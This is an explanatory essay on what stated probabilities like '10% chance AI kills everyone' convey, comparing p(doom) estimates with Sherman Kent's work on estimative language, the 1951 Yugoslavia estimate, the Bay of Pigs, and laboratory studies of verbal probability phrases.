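# Verbal probability phrases and what "ten percent" conveys in talk of AI catastrophe

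## What a stated probability can mean

Since about 2023, researchers and executives who build artificial intelligence have told the public some version of "There is a ten percent chance that AI kills everyone." The best-known version dates from September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts how the figure soon reached lawmakers and investors. How they should have interpreted it depends on what kind of claim the percentage expresses, and there are at least three possibilities.

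Under the *quantity reading*, the speaker reports how strongly he or she believes that AI will kill everyone, and 10% is the exact or rounded strength of that belief. Under the *threshold reading*, the speaker claims that the risk is large enough to require action, and 10% is sufficient for that claim because it is far above the risk people accept elsewhere. Under the *marker reading*, the speaker uses the number as a conventional sign of seriousness or worry, much as people say "a million thanks" without meaning a literal million, so the exact number carries little information.

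If the speaker had said 5% instead of 10%, the stated risk would be half as large on the quantity reading. On the threshold reading, the claim would be the same, provided that 5% also meets the threshold. On the marker reading, it would be the same gesture, perhaps a little milder.

Threshold reasoning appears mostly in arguments about policy. A reader commenting under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar responses, since either should be reduced by a few orders of magnitude. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes an argument that doesn't depend on the initial risk. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a thousandth of a world population of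 just over eight billion.

Two articles also support the marker reading. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced the number as a way to signal an opinion, with a high one making the speaker a "doomer". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) described a "ritual exchange" of estimates and wondered whether it starts serious conversations or helps people avoid them.

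One speaker may intend more than one of these things. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2023 gave "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and added that he took it quite seriously. In a single interview reported by Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, first said that the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that pretty much all experts can agree on that. He then narrowed the range to 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess". The first range sounds like a threshold claim (the danger is not negligible), and the second sounds like a quantity, but by calling it a guess he withdrew much of the precision it had suggested.

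Speakers and listeners can also understand the same figure differently. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug, and take it as a warning.

### Credences and probability phrases

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so 10% is a credence of 0.1. Credences are usually explained through bets. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an undated explainer, uses the example of a sports match. Someone who thinks team A has a 20% chance of winning might bet on it at odds of 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met. At those odds a stake of 1 wins 4, and the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. For a credence of 10%, the break-even odds are 9 to 1. A bet on human extinction is only a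 thought experiment, because nobody could collect on it. According to the same explainer, people's numbers may also change with what they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new, which suggests that this sort of credence is imprecise.

The main alternative to stating a credence is using a *probability phrase*, a word or expression that conveys likelihood without a number, such as "unlikely" or "serious possibility". The same phrase can stand for very different probabilities. One person who says "I'm optimistic" about AI may put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, while another who says it puts the chance below 20%. *What is "p(doom)"?* gives this ambiguity as the reason to prefer numbers. The argument is good, but it assumes that people use the numbers as quantities. If they use "10%" as loosely as "serious possibility", they could still mean different things by the same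 number.

Even a sincere speaker may have more than one number to report. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of a book about AI extinction, includes a 2024 remark by Hinton that he thought the risk was more than 50%. He explained at the time that he did not usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that he reached 10% to 20% by taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. Both figures are credences, but the higher one is his own impression of the arguments and the lower one is his view all things considered. A listener who hears only "10 to 20%" cannot tell which kind of credence it is.

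Speakers may also lower the probabilities they state in public. The careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years was between 1% and 10%. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that, judging by private correspondence with researchers, more than 80% of specialists put the chance above 10%. Private correspondence is weak evidence about a whole field, but if the commenter was right, the published range understated the credences it was supposed to summarise, and readers would have mistaken it for what specialists believed.

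### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Suppose a forecaster has given a 10% chance to each of 100 separate events. If 9 of them happen, her forecasts were well calibrated. If 30 happen, her "10%" has in practice meant something like 30%, and a listener who knows her record should interpret it that way.

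If 100 independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the number that happen will average 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Luck easily explains the first result of nine, which is a third of a standard deviation below the average, but it hardly explains the second result of thirty, which is nearly seven standard deviations above it.

The check is weak when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster's "10%" events happen 30% of the time, and we look at only ten of her forecasts. The chance that one or none of them comes true is 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 15%, and in those cases her forecasts will look sound. A single forecast can hardly be checked, since "10%" allows for the event happening or not happening. The check therefore needs many forecasts whose deadlines have passed and whose outcomes people can agree on. Harford credits the psychologist Philip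 Tetlock with making this a discipline for expert forecasters, which involves tying the forecast to some objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" if the forecast is the death of all humans.

Part of the trouble is that extinction could happen only once. If a hundred researchers each give it a 10% chance, a single outcome resolves all their forecasts, so they don't count as a hundred separate forecasts here.

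Anyone who looks back in 2036 at an extinction forecast made in 2026 will find that the event did not happen, whether the danger was 0.1%, 10% or 90%, because nobody would be left to look if it had. The lowest forecast would therefore score best in a simple tally in every future where someone survives to do the tallying, so survivors' records alone cannot count for or against a forecaster. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their survival as some evidence that the danger was small. Even if they may, it is weak evidence for choosing between the forecasts people actually argue about. A forecaster who said 2% gave survival a 98% chance and one who said 10% gave it 90%, so surviving shifts the odds between them by a factor of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.

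Forecasts of extinction can be tested only indirectly. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. The systems estimate the chances of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can be scored because people will see whether those disasters happen. It is unclear how much a good record on accidents that kill a thousand people would support an estimate of extinction risk, since the causes may have little in common.

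People can still have credences in extinction, but their listeners have no track record to use in interpreting the number. If events a forecaster gave a 10% chance had happened 30% of the time, listeners could read that forecaster's "10%" as 30%.

### What p(doom) refers to

People who work on AI often say "my p(doom) is 10%" for short. *P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and speakers differ on what counts as doom.

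The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI risk. The French-language Canadian newspaper *L'Express*, relying on a *New York Times* article, also traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009, and it credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular later. In 2010, Tyler used the term to warn that people who wanted to know p(DOOM) should not ask an organisation that raised money by predicting doom.

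The term "P(doom)" came into general use in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Hinton left Google soon afterwards and began warning the public. In July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions for months. In December, Business Insider explained the term to its readers as slang.

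Public definitions of p(doom) differ. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, also for Axios, noted that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. If that loss of control is irreversible, it is called permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even comfortably, but no longer decide what happens to them. Some people who count only literal extinction give a p(doom) of about zero even though they think AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity, because they expect it to keep a few thousand humans alive for study.

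One person's estimate can vary widely depending on which outcome is being estimated. In April 2023, Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI at 20%, the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years at 46%. A list of p(doom) estimates could give any of the three as his.

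Deadlines and conditions vary as well. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King notes that the term can mean, among other things, that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies shortly after the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) or superintelligence. The podcaster Lex Fridman has given about 10%, apparently meaning death by AI at any time in the future. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. A 10% chance averages about 1% a year over a decade and about 0.1% a year over a century, so two people who both say "ten percent" may differ tenfold in the risk they assign to next year.

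A conditional estimate must be multiplied by the probability of its condition to give an overall figure. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and extinction a 50% chance if it arrives, has an overall figure of 10% from that route. Someone who is certain that it will arrive but thinks it fairly safe can also reach 10%, though the two would want very different things from a government.

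### What would tell the readings apart

Even if the number cannot be scored, how people produce it and respond to it may show what kind of number it is. One piece of evidence is *heaping*, the bunching of numerical answers at round values such as 0, 5, 10 and 50. Some heaping comes from ordinary rounding, which is consistent with the quantity reading, but heavy bunching at values that double as figures of speech would favour the marker reading.

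The *elicitation format* is the form in which a questioner asks for a probability, such as a percentage or "1 in X". People reporting a settled credence should give much the same answer in either format.

Coherence across related questions is a stricter test. Someone who means the numbers as quantities cannot give extinction a higher chance by 2050 than by 2100. Christiano's estimates pass a similar check, since the 22% he gave to takeover, the 9% to most humans dying in some other way and the 15% to other irreversible failures add up to his total of 46%.

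Listeners who would respond to 5% and 20% in the same way are treating the number as a threshold or a marker, whatever the speaker meant by it. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) suspects something similar in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She thinks the 10% sounds scientific, as though the expert knew something other people do not, and lends authority to a claim that would otherwise seem wild.

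## "Serious possibility": the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia

The best-known failure of a probability phrase concerns a possible invasion of Yugoslavia, which never happened. Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito, had broken with the Soviet Union in 1948, and by early 1951 the armies of the neighbouring Soviet satellites (Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania) were growing. American officials wanted to know whether those armies would attack. The CIA answered in NIE-29, a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the common judgement of the American intelligence agencies.

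In a draft dated 13 February, the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), the analysts wrote that the satellites were able to attack, but that recent indications "neither prove nor disprove" an intention to do so. The final text of 20 March went further. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from later that year, reproduces its main conclusion. The Kremlin might expect the satellites to win without effective Western intervention, it might expect large-scale Western support for Yugoslavia and decide that an attack carried too great a risk of general war, or it might be ready for general war and attack regardless. The analysts could not tell which course the Kremlin would choose, but they believed, judging by the satellites' military and propaganda preparations, that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility."

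Sherman Kent, a historian, sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which had agreed to that sentence. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the Board had had in mind. Kent said his own estimate was around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

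One member thought the chance of an attack was 20 percent and another thought it was 80 percent, yet both had accepted the same sentence. About twenty specialists had worked on the text, and the heads of the intelligence agencies had reviewed it after the Board, without anyone noticing the disagreement. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in five months, and Kent wondered whether the Board had really agreed on any of the others.

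Kent's essay is the only source for these odds, and he wrote it more than thirteen years after the event. He asked what odds his colleagues had had in mind when they agreed to the wording, so their answers combine what they believed about Soviet intentions with what they thought the words could cover. Members who answered 20% and 80% might both have read "serious possibility" as a threshold, meaning "likely enough to prepare for", and agreed to it for that reason. The planning chairman clearly wanted a quantity, though, since he asked for odds and was surprised by the answer, and Kent wrote that the Board had been trying to quote odds.

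The phrase remained in use after the discovery. On 4 May the CIA published its *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which listed new developments such as the arrival of jet aircraft in the satellites and the movement of Bulgarian units towards the Yugoslav border. It found that these developments gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility" of an attack, but did not conclude that one would come. Readers who had started at 20% and 65% could each raise their figure a little on seeing this and remain as far apart as before.

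No attack came in 1951. In January 1952 the agencies published another estimate, *Probable Developments in Yugoslavia and the Likelihood of Attack Upon Yugoslavia* (1952), which covered the year ahead. The peaceful outcome moderately favours the lower odds of attack. The lowest member had given peace an 80% chance and Kent had given it 35%, so the outcome shifts the odds between their forecasts towards the lowest member's by a factor of 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3. We cannot tell from it how great the danger was in March. According to *Soviet Invasion of Yugoslavia*, a page on the website GlobalSecurity, Stalin was in fact planning an all-out invasion. That is a weak source for so large a claim, but a plan that nobody carried out is compatible with the peace of 1951. Western aid may also have lowered the risk after the estimate appeared, since the American president announced a $29 million grant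 to Yugoslavia in April. NIE-29 itself cannot be scored for calibration, because the analysts gave no number.

### Why "possible" should stand alone

Kent thought the Board was wrong to attach an adjective to "possibility". He explained why with the example of an officer reporting on aerial photographs, who can state as fact that there is an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The officer can say that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because the evidence makes him about 90% certain. But nobody may be able to know whether the other country will lengthen the runway, because its leaders may not have decided yet. Whether Yugoslavia would be attacked may have been unknowable for the same reason.

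Kent wanted analysts to choose a phrase that conveyed the odds when they had enough evidence to estimate them. When they didn't, and the matter was important, he wanted them to write that it was "possible" and say nothing more about its likelihood. The word would then mean only that the event was neither certain nor impossible. In a race with ten horses, Kent wrote, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. By calling an event "possible", the analyst would still alert the reader to make contingency plans. Kent warned that this works only if analysts save the word for important matters, because readers who see it constantly will stop noticing it.

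Kent's first rule was therefore that "possible" and its relatives must never take a modifier. He knew that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent, and that "remotely possible" can mean less than 5 percent. He disliked this usage but found it clear enough. An adjective that raises the probability, as in "serious possibility" or "great possibility", confuses readers because they can't tell how much higher it is meant to be. "Serious" is also ambiguous because it can describe how bad an invasion would be as well as how likely it is.

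One reason analysts used such phrases was that, by convention, they could not write that something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, Kent recalled, their superiors would ask what they were paid for, or would flatter them as the experts and threaten to get the figures from people who knew less. In his example, an official demands the number and type of missiles China will have on a date years ahead. The analysts would give in, with reservations. Once they had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case the tables became separated from the text, they printed a warning across them in red that nobody should use the numbers without the accompanying cautions.

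Axios reported that some people who work in AI laboratories use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Kent reserved the bare word "possible" for such cases, where nobody can estimate the probability. A listener who hears "10%" has no way of knowing that it isn't an estimate.

### Kent's chart and its footnotes

Kent and his colleague Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the Board, drew up a chart for matters where analysts could estimate the odds. They first listed 11 phrases that seemed to express different degrees of likelihood, then attached odds to each. Kent soon decided that they should have started with the odds. The intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions, and even if an analyst did occasionally arrive at exact odds, a phrase could not convey them to the reader. Their second version started with the odds and had only five grades between certainty and impossibility.

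| Phrase | Chance in Kent's chart | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | |
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | |

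If the Board had used this chart, it could not have agreed on NIE-29 so easily. Kent's 65% and the highest member's 80% both fall under "probable", while the lowest member's 20% falls at the bottom of "probably not", so the members would have had to argue about which phrase to print.

The chart has gaps (a 15% chance has no phrase), and Kent did not treat its figures as exact. In a note to readers he explained that "unlikely", which belongs with "probably not", means odds of about three to one against, or a chance of 25%. He added that if analysts wrote that Fidel Castro would almost certainly not try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they would still mean there was an appreciable chance, "say five percent or less", that he would.

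A 10% chance also falls under "almost certainly not". Kent recognized the problem with such phrases in a footnote about a 30% chance that something important is the case. That chance is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than he means to. Kent's only remedy was to use a few more words. The problem should be greater for a 10% chance of catastrophe, because "almost certainly not" agrees with the chart but might still persuade a reader to stop worrying.

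In another footnote, Kent discusses phrases that express likelihood twice, such as "we believe it likely that". Analysts had come to treat "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so on the chart "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75%. Kent wrote that a literal reading would require multiplying the two, which gives about 56% and turns odds of 3 to 1 into odds worse than 3 to 2. (Strictly, the product is a minimum, because the event could still happen if the analysts were wrong to think it likely.) He called the multiplication ridiculous, since writers who add "we believe" are almost always trying to sound modest, not to change the odds. He would have ruled that "likely" expresses the odds and "we believe" adds nothing to them.

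The sentence in NIE-29 repeats the same fault several times. The analysts wrote that they believed that the preparations indicated that an attack should be considered a serious possibility, instead of writing that it was one. Kent also objected to "indicates", because writers who use it rarely explain what persuaded them or how strong the evidence is.

Even people who liked numbers as Kent did disagreed about what the words meant. Photo-interpreters, who identify what aerial photographs show, called an identification "possible" when it was reasonable and more likely than the alternatives, which was roughly what Kent meant by "probable". Their "probable" was close to his "almost certain". An analyst who copied "possible" from one of their reports into an estimate that followed Kent's rules would have lost most of the information the word carried.

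### The poets

Some of Kent's colleagues opposed the whole project. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" to be slightly disapproving. He thought the poets had given up too early. They seemed to him to believe that a writer on uncertain human affairs can communicate only in the broadest sense, and that nothing can be done if readers sometimes get the wrong message.

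The poets had better arguments than this suggests. One told Kent that he was not a mathematician but more like a sociologist, using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The same colleague defended loose expressions such as "may well" and "just possible" as useful. For example, an analyst might write that Khrushchev may well have had a certain idea in the back of his mind. Everybody knows the analyst lacks the evidence to write "probably", so a term for definite odds would make him look silly, but "may" alone would lose something. Kent agreed that something is lost, but said it was a hint of odds that the writer was unwilling to state. He called this fudging, and the poets invited him to write something that fudged nothing.

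Kent conceded one of their points completely. There are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and those readers will not notice the distinctions a careful writer makes. A writer who tries hard to be precise may therefore fail where one who wants to convey only a general idea succeeds. Kent wrote, "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

This concession matters for numbers too, because the poets' argument isn't limited to phrases. A chart can standardize what writers mean by a phrase, but not how readers take it. A reader who wants only the general idea could likewise treat "65%" as "they're worried".

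The chart did not become standard in Kent's time. Some estimates offices pasted it on their walls and CIA officers showed it in lectures at war colleges, but other officials laughed at it or never learned what it was about. Foster left early on, and Kent dropped the idea of printing the chart in the back of every estimate. He doubted that anyone could have enforced its vocabulary, since no drafter would tell the director of the CIA that his handwritten revision used a forbidden word. When the CIA republished Kent's essay, the agency noted that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". Intelligence agencies have since adopted official scales that tie phrases to ranges of numbers.

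### "Fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Ten years after NIE-29, a similar phrase figured in the decision to back an invasion of Cuba. In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Castro, and President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the plan. They replied in a memorandum of 3 February that, despite its shortcomings, "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success".

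As Friedman recounts in *War and Chance* (2019), the officer who wrote the report, David Gray, intended "fair chance" as a warning, like a grade of C on a test. Gray told a historian fifteen years later that the Joint Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten, and that he still regretted not insisting on figures. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled understanding that the chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, took the phrase to mean that the plan should have accomplished its mission. Supporters of the invasion quoted "fair chance" in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the invasion failed in April, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

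Shoup's recollection deserves more trust than Gray's or McNamara's. Gray and McNamara described their doubts after the invasion had failed, when it was more comfortable to have had them. Hindsight is less likely to explain Shoup's account, because he admitted to an optimistic reading only weeks after events had proved it wrong.

The memorandum contained more than one phrase to interpret, and a reader could find support in it for either view, though Friedman treats the confusion as a simple matter of semantics. The chiefs wrote that the air attacks, the parachute drop and the landing "should be successful" under stated conditions, and they gave a favourable overall assessment of initial military success. They also wrote that the logistics were "marginal at best", that their knowledge of the exiles' fighting ability was second- and third-hand, and that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable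 popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces.

The phrase also came with conditions that were easy to leave out when quoting it. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the "fair chance" depended on the invaders getting significant local support within the first two days. If the plan had a 30% chance of success with that support and no chance without it, and the chance of getting the support was even, then the overall chance of success was only 15%. The chiefs had also been assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, but the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs.

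On Kent's chart, a three-in-ten chance of success is "probably not". If Gray had written that the plan would probably not succeed, its supporters could hardly have quoted him in its favour. "Three in ten" would have been equally hard to quote as support, and Kennedy would have known how likely the chiefs thought success was.

### The NATO officers' exercise

The Yugoslav and Cuban cases depend on people's memories of what they had meant or understood. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and Kelly, 1977), a manual for the American military, describes two cases in which people put numbers to a text in front of them. In one, an intelligence analyst had written that a ceasefire was holding but "could be broken within a week". When asked for a number, he said he had meant a 30% chance that it would be broken. A colleague who had helped him prepare the statement put the chance at 80%.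 Until then, they had believed they agreed. Kent listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", so under his rules neither of them should have read any odds into it.

The other case was an exercise that NATO intelligence analysts ran with 23 officers who were used to reading intelligence reports and ranged in rank from squadron leader to lieutenant general. The officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", which differed only in the phrase for likelihood, and wrote down the percentage they would attach to each if they read it in an intelligence article. Most gave similar percentages for "better than even", but the answers for most other phrases varied greatly.

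The officers' answers are better evidence of a difference in meaning than Kent's survey of the Board. The officers all judged the same event and were asked about the sentence, whereas Kent's colleagues were reporting their own judgement. But an officer who thought an invasion far-fetched may still have given every sentence a lower probability. Twenty-three people is also a small group, and the surrounding text in a real report might have narrowed the range of answers.

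Barclay and colleagues marked Kent's ranges on their graph of the officers' answers. The officers knew his scale, but their answers did not follow it. The poets could have predicted this, since seeing a definition does not necessarily change how people read. Even if the officers had followed the scale, its wider ranges would have left considerable room for disagreement.

The handbook recommends numbers instead, provided speakers choose them carefully to reflect their uncertainty. One of its methods uses a disk with a spinning pointer and an orange sector. The speaker widens or narrows the sector until the pointer seems as likely to stop on orange as the event is to happen, then reads the probability off the back of the disk. Someone who really thinks an event has a 10% chance should stop when about a tenth of the disk is orange.

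## Laboratory studies of the numbers people give to words

Psychologists have run exercises like the NATO officers' since the 1960s, often with more people and longer lists of phrases. The average number people give to most phrases changes little from group to group, but people within a group disagree widely about what the same phrase means.

In an early experiment, reported in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) collected numbers for 41 phrases from 188 people. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. If the two phrases were symmetric around 50%, "quite unlikely" would have come out at 21%, so the negative phrase is the stronger of the two.

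Average answers seem to depend little on how the question is asked. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, measured 18 phrases in three ways. People gave the single number that best matched each phrase, then the range of numbers it could cover, and then chose the phrases that suited 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. The three sets of results agreed closely with each other and with earlier studies. Phrases containing "probable" meant the same as phrases containing "likely".

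In 2022 Vogel and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled many such studies into a weighted average for each phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined these averages with three older sets, including Lichtenstein and Newman's, in a table of 115 expressions with an average of 336 ratings for each. The table gives "likely" as about 66%, "very likely" as 85% and "almost certain" as 92%. The pooling is rough, because some of the original studies asked for percentages and others for ranges or ratings on a scale, which Duan and colleagues had to convert. The table also gives "absolutely certain" as 92%, though few people would use it interchangeably with "almost certain".

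### How far individuals differ

An average can also be a number that hardly anyone has in mind. Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies in 1990 and found that groups broadly agreed about most words, but not about "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that the average for "possible" is about 37%, but that people split between answers near zero and near 50%. If 30% of people said 5% and the rest said 50%, the average would be 36.5%, which nobody said. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" without implying any odds, but many readers evidently assign it odds anyway.

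People agree most on the numbers for phrases near the ends of the scale, such as "almost certain", and near the middle, such as "even odds", and least on the numbers for phrases in between. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) lists more than a dozen studies that found large differences between people, including studies of soldiers, doctors and schoolchildren.

Reading a phrase in the text of a real report can increase disagreement about what number it stands for. In 1982, Beyth-Marom asked a group of political forecasters to put numbers on 14 common phrases twice, first in a bare list and then in paragraphs from reports that their own organisation had published. For most phrases, they disagreed more the second time. Beyth-Marom suggested that the paragraphs contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", which each forecaster interpreted differently,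 and that some forecasters gave their own opinion of the event instead of translating the phrase. How good or bad the event seemed may also have influenced them. Two later studies by Brun and Teigen also found more disagreement when people read phrases in context.

In 1985, Budescu and Wallsten tested whether people interpret probability phrases differently from each other or are merely inconsistent. They had psychology graduate students and faculty members translate the same phrases into numbers more than once, and found that answers varied far more between people than within one person. They also had them rank the phrases, to check whether they agreed about the words and only used percentages differently. Some people ranked a pair of phrases in one order and others in the opposite order, so they disagreed about the words too.

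A listener could in principle learn what a particular speaker means by a phrase, just as one can learn from a forecaster's record how to interpret her "10%". Dhami and Wallsten reported in 2005 that people use very different sets of phrases, but that phrases with the same rank in two people's sets have similar meanings. If one person's third-weakest phrase is "doubtful" and another's is "a slim chance", the two phrases probably mean about the same thing. To compare ranks this way, a listener has to know the speaker's whole set of phrases, and a newspaper reader usually sees only one.

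Speakers are also less consistent than the translation studies suggest. In an experiment by Budescu, Wallsten and a colleague, 20 people saw 11 probabilities as coloured sectors on a spinner and described each one six times in their own words, using 111 different phrases in all. In about half the cases, the probabilities that one person described with the same phrase varied more than the phrase's typical probability varied from person to person.

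### A phrase as a curve

Asking for one number also hides that several probabilities can fit a phrase, some better than others. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, therefore described the meaning of a phrase with a *membership function*, a curve that gives each probability a value from 0 (doesn't fit the phrase at all) to 1 (fits perfectly).

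To measure the curve, the experimenters showed a volunteer a phrase and two spinners with coloured sectors of different sizes. The volunteer judged which spinner fitted the phrase better, and by how much. From many of these judgments, the experimenters could work out how well each probability fitted the phrase relative to the others, and scale the results so that the best fit was 1. Each person had their own curve for each phrase.

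Here are two curves for "unlikely", with invented values:

| Probability | Fit for reader A | Fit for reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

For reader A, "unlikely" fits 20% perfectly, 10% and 30% fairly well, and 50% not at all. These values measure fit, not probability. They add up to 2.4, and the 0.6 beside 10% does not mean there is a 60% chance that the speaker meant 10%.

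One way to reduce a curve to a single number is to take its peak, which is 20% for A and 10% for B. Another is to average the probabilities, weighting each by its fit. For A this gives

(0.6 × 10 + 1.0 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 40) / 2.4 = 52 / 2.4,

or about 22%, and the same calculation for B gives about 15%. A range depends on how good a fit a person demands. If A counts any probability with a fit of at least 0.5, then "unlikely" covers 10% to 30%, but if A insists on a perfect fit, only 20% remains. This may be why few volunteers in some experiments gave a range when they were free to give either a range or a single number.

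Suppose a speaker thinks some disaster has a 10% chance of happening and calls it "unlikely". Reader B, going by the peak of the curve, will also take the word to mean 10%. Reader A will take it to mean 20%, although A would agree that "unlikely" fairly describes a 10% chance. A speaker can therefore choose a phrase that the listener finds acceptable and still convey twice the intended risk.

Real curves differ in much the same way. In a 1990 experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak, like A's, and 25% fell steadily from the lowest probabilities, like B's. Some of the falling curves may have had a peak below the lowest probability tested. For B, for example, "unlikely" might describe a one-in-a-million chance less well than a 10% chance.

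The curves could simply reflect the odd task of comparing spinners. To check this, Wallsten and colleagues showed volunteers two phrases and one probability and asked which phrase described it better. The curves predicted the answers. This is a weak test because the two tasks are similar, but in other experiments the curves also helped to predict how quickly people could say which of two expressions meant the higher chance. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared the method of pairing spinners with a quicker one, in which people rate each probability directly, and found that the two produced much the same curves.

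Most people's curves were wide. When Wallsten and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could mean, the typical person's range spanned about 10 percentage points for "almost impossible" and more than 50 for "possible".

Numbers can be vague too. Mullet and Rivet had French-speaking children and adolescents read sentences about a pupil's chances of passing or failing at school, some with phrases such as "doubtful" and some with numbers such as "a one-in-four chance". The readers marked the chance on a scale without numbers, and their marks varied about as much for the numerical sentences as for the verbal ones. In a similar task, Shapiro and Wallsten found numbers less vague than words but not completely precise. Budescu and Wallsten expected people to treat a number as more precise if they knew it came from extensive records of how often something happens,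 but knew of no study that had tested this. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so a listener would have some reason to treat "10%" as covering a range.

### Why speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Most people would rather give a probability in words and receive it as a number. Brun and Teigen found in 1988 that 50 of 66 doctors preferred to express their judgements in words, while 38 of 64 patients preferred to get numbers. Wallsten and colleagues later surveyed 442 students, and 65% preferred to use words when telling others a probability, while 70% preferred to be given numbers.

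People also act on their stated preference for giving words but receiving numbers. Erev and Cohen asked four basketball experts for the chances of events in coming games, and three of the four used words for almost every prediction. Of 21 students who then made predictions for other people to use, 14 also chose words. The people who had to make decisions could look at either verbal or numerical predictions, and 75% always looked at the numbers. Nearly half of them wanted numbers from others but used words themselves, and hardly anyone did the reverse.

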